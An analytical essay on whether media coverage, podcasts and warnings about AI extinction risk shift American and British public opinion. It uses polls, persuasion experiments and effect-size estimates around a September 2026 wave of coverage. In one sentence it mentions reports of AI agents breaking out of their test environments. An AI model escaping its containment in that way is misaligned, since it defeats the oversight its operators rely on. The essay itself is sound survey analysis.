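The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than others, or harder because many already agree.

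The share who agreed with the sentence rose only to 96%, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. This is the sort of change to expect when nearly everyone already agrees.

### September 2026 as a natural test

The weeks of coverage after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people than any experiment has. If the coverage changed opinion, pollsters who asked the same question before and after should have found a shift.

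In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of people who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in the poll released on 30 September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. The share had risen by 11 points in the year before March.

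The warnings weren't mainly about daily life, so the flat result on Quinnipiac's question doesn't show that the warnings failed. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines changed beliefs about extinction but had little effect on beliefs about other harms, so a flat result is roughly what their findings would predict.

A question about extinction would be a fairer test, but the most striking September figures have no earlier equivalent. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but Quinnipiac's March poll did not include that question. The 80% who said they were concerned in March were answering a question about AI in general, so the difference does not show a fall in concern. *Politico*'s poll, which The Express Tribune reported as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", also measured opinion only after the warnings.

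YouGov has been asking about AI causing the end of the human race for longer. In September it reported that concern had risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives. Some of that rise may be recent. About a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, so the rise among liberals alone should lift the national figure by nearly five points, but in spring 2026 that figure was about the same as in 2023. Either moderates had become less concerned by then, or part of the liberals' rise came after the spring. If part of it did come after the spring, it could have come in July, when news of the attack on Hugging Face broke, as easily as in September.

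In the middle of the coverage, YouGov published a poll from 18–21 September under a headline that described concerns about AI as "rising quickly", which is some evidence that opinion was moving. In Britain, where the same warnings made news that week, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also described a rise. But a rise isn't necessarily a response to the latest news, because these figures also move in quieter periods. Between March and June 2025, without a wave of coverage like that of September 2026, YouGov found that concern about the end of the human race rose by six points and the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society went from 40% to 47%. A six-point rise in autumn 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the coverage had changed opinion.

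Worry about jobs was also growing before Coxon resigned. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Because of this earlier rise, attributing the whole change between 2025 and late 2026 to the events of September would overstate their effect.

The national totals may also hide large shifts in opposite directions. Six days after the resignation, President Trump called the fears a hoax, which means many Republicans heard the warning and its rejection in the same week. If Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, the average could stay the same. The flat trend among conservatives and the steep one among liberals would fit this, although the two groups had begun to diverge before Trump's posts.

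Polls show no jump in the importance Americans give to AI as an issue. In Gallup's polling, the share naming technology as the country's main problem rounded to 1% both in April and after September's warnings. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation, the leading issue for four years, had become more important than ever. At the end of the month, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. AI could have risen slightly from a very low level without changing any of these results. Agenda-setting theory would have predicted a larger rise, but the coverage lasted only weeks, while prices had been high for years.

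Some people did react strongly. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who stopped abruptly in the street when she came across the warnings on social media after taking her children to school. A poll could easily miss such a reaction, because someone who was already "very concerned" in March can't choose a stronger answer in September.

### Why it is hard to credit a particular show

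Podcasters and video makers often hear from people who say an episode changed their minds. These messages are probably sincere, but they come from the small part of the audience that writes in, and they don't show how many people were unaffected or became less worried.

Comparing a show's audience with everyone else doesn't establish whether the show changed anyone's beliefs, because people who are already worried are more likely to choose worrying content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of 100 people are worried about AI. Ten of the 50 worried people watch a channel about its dangers, and so do five of the 50 who aren't worried. Even if the channel persuades nobody, a survey of the group will find that 67% of viewers are worried (10 of 15), compared with 47% of the others (40 of 85), a gap of 20 points.

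In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone, according to MarketingProfs. Learning about AI may have made these respondents worry, or worry may have led them to learn about it. People who enjoy science fiction may also be more likely both to learn about AI and to worry about it.

People's own use of AI also makes the effect of coverage harder to isolate. About a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly in June 2025, and YouGov found that 51% of them expected AI to benefit society. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Over the same year, people saw colleagues lose work, heard about data centers planned nearby and read about AI agents that broke out of their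 test environments. If a podcast's listeners became more concerned during that year, any of these could have been the cause.

Incidents also cause coverage. Reporters, comedians and podcasters talked about the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have alarmed many people without them. When an event and its coverage arrive together, researchers can't tell from a poll how much opinion would have changed if fewer shows had mentioned the event.

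Pollsters could do more to separate these causes. They seldom ask people what they watched or heard, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on American attitudes to AI are rare. The Annenberg surveys come closest to what is needed, because most respondents are the same each time. If pollsters asked such a group before a wave of coverage which programmes they followed, they could compare how views changed afterwards among followers and among others who had started with similar views. Better still, researchers could run an experiment in which they offer a random half of participants money to follow a podcast for several months, as Chmel and colleagues did with video creators, and ask everyone about AI at the end and again half a year later.

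### How large an effect is plausible

The headline experiments give a rough upper figure for the effect of one brief exposure. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is typical, an increase of 0.25 points would be about 0.2 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a shift of that size would move about eight people in 100 from "no" to "yes".

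That effect is on attentive readers' belief, moments after reading, that AI could cause a catastrophe. For someone who half-listens to a single podcast episode, a lasting change of zero to three points in 100 is reasonable but only a guess, since neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares questioned people again weeks later. The 12-point rise in newcomers' estimates at Harvard suggests that an hour of argument can change beliefs more among people who have never heard the case. But those estimates are a different measure, of how probable each person thinks a catastrophe is, and there was no control group.

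There is better evidence that repeated exposure to a trusted host changes people's views, although it isn't about AI. Chmel and colleagues found effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to about four to eight people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. These effects are no larger than the immediate effect of five headlines, but they are more impressive because they appeared in people's general political views after ordinary social media use, not in answers about something they had read a minute earlier. For AI, the effect could be larger among listeners who have thought little about the subject and smaller on questions where most people are already worried. A host who mocks warnings about AI might move listeners just as far in the other direction.

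Even if a podcast changes many listeners' minds, effects of this size would barely show in national polls. If a tenth of adults followed a host who changed the minds of 8% of them, national opinion would shift by 0.8 percentage points. To distinguish that shift from chance, a pollster would need to interview about 30,000 people before and another 30,000 after. If half of all adults heard similar warnings from several hosts they trusted, the shift could reach four points, which two ordinary polls of about 1,200 people each might just detect.
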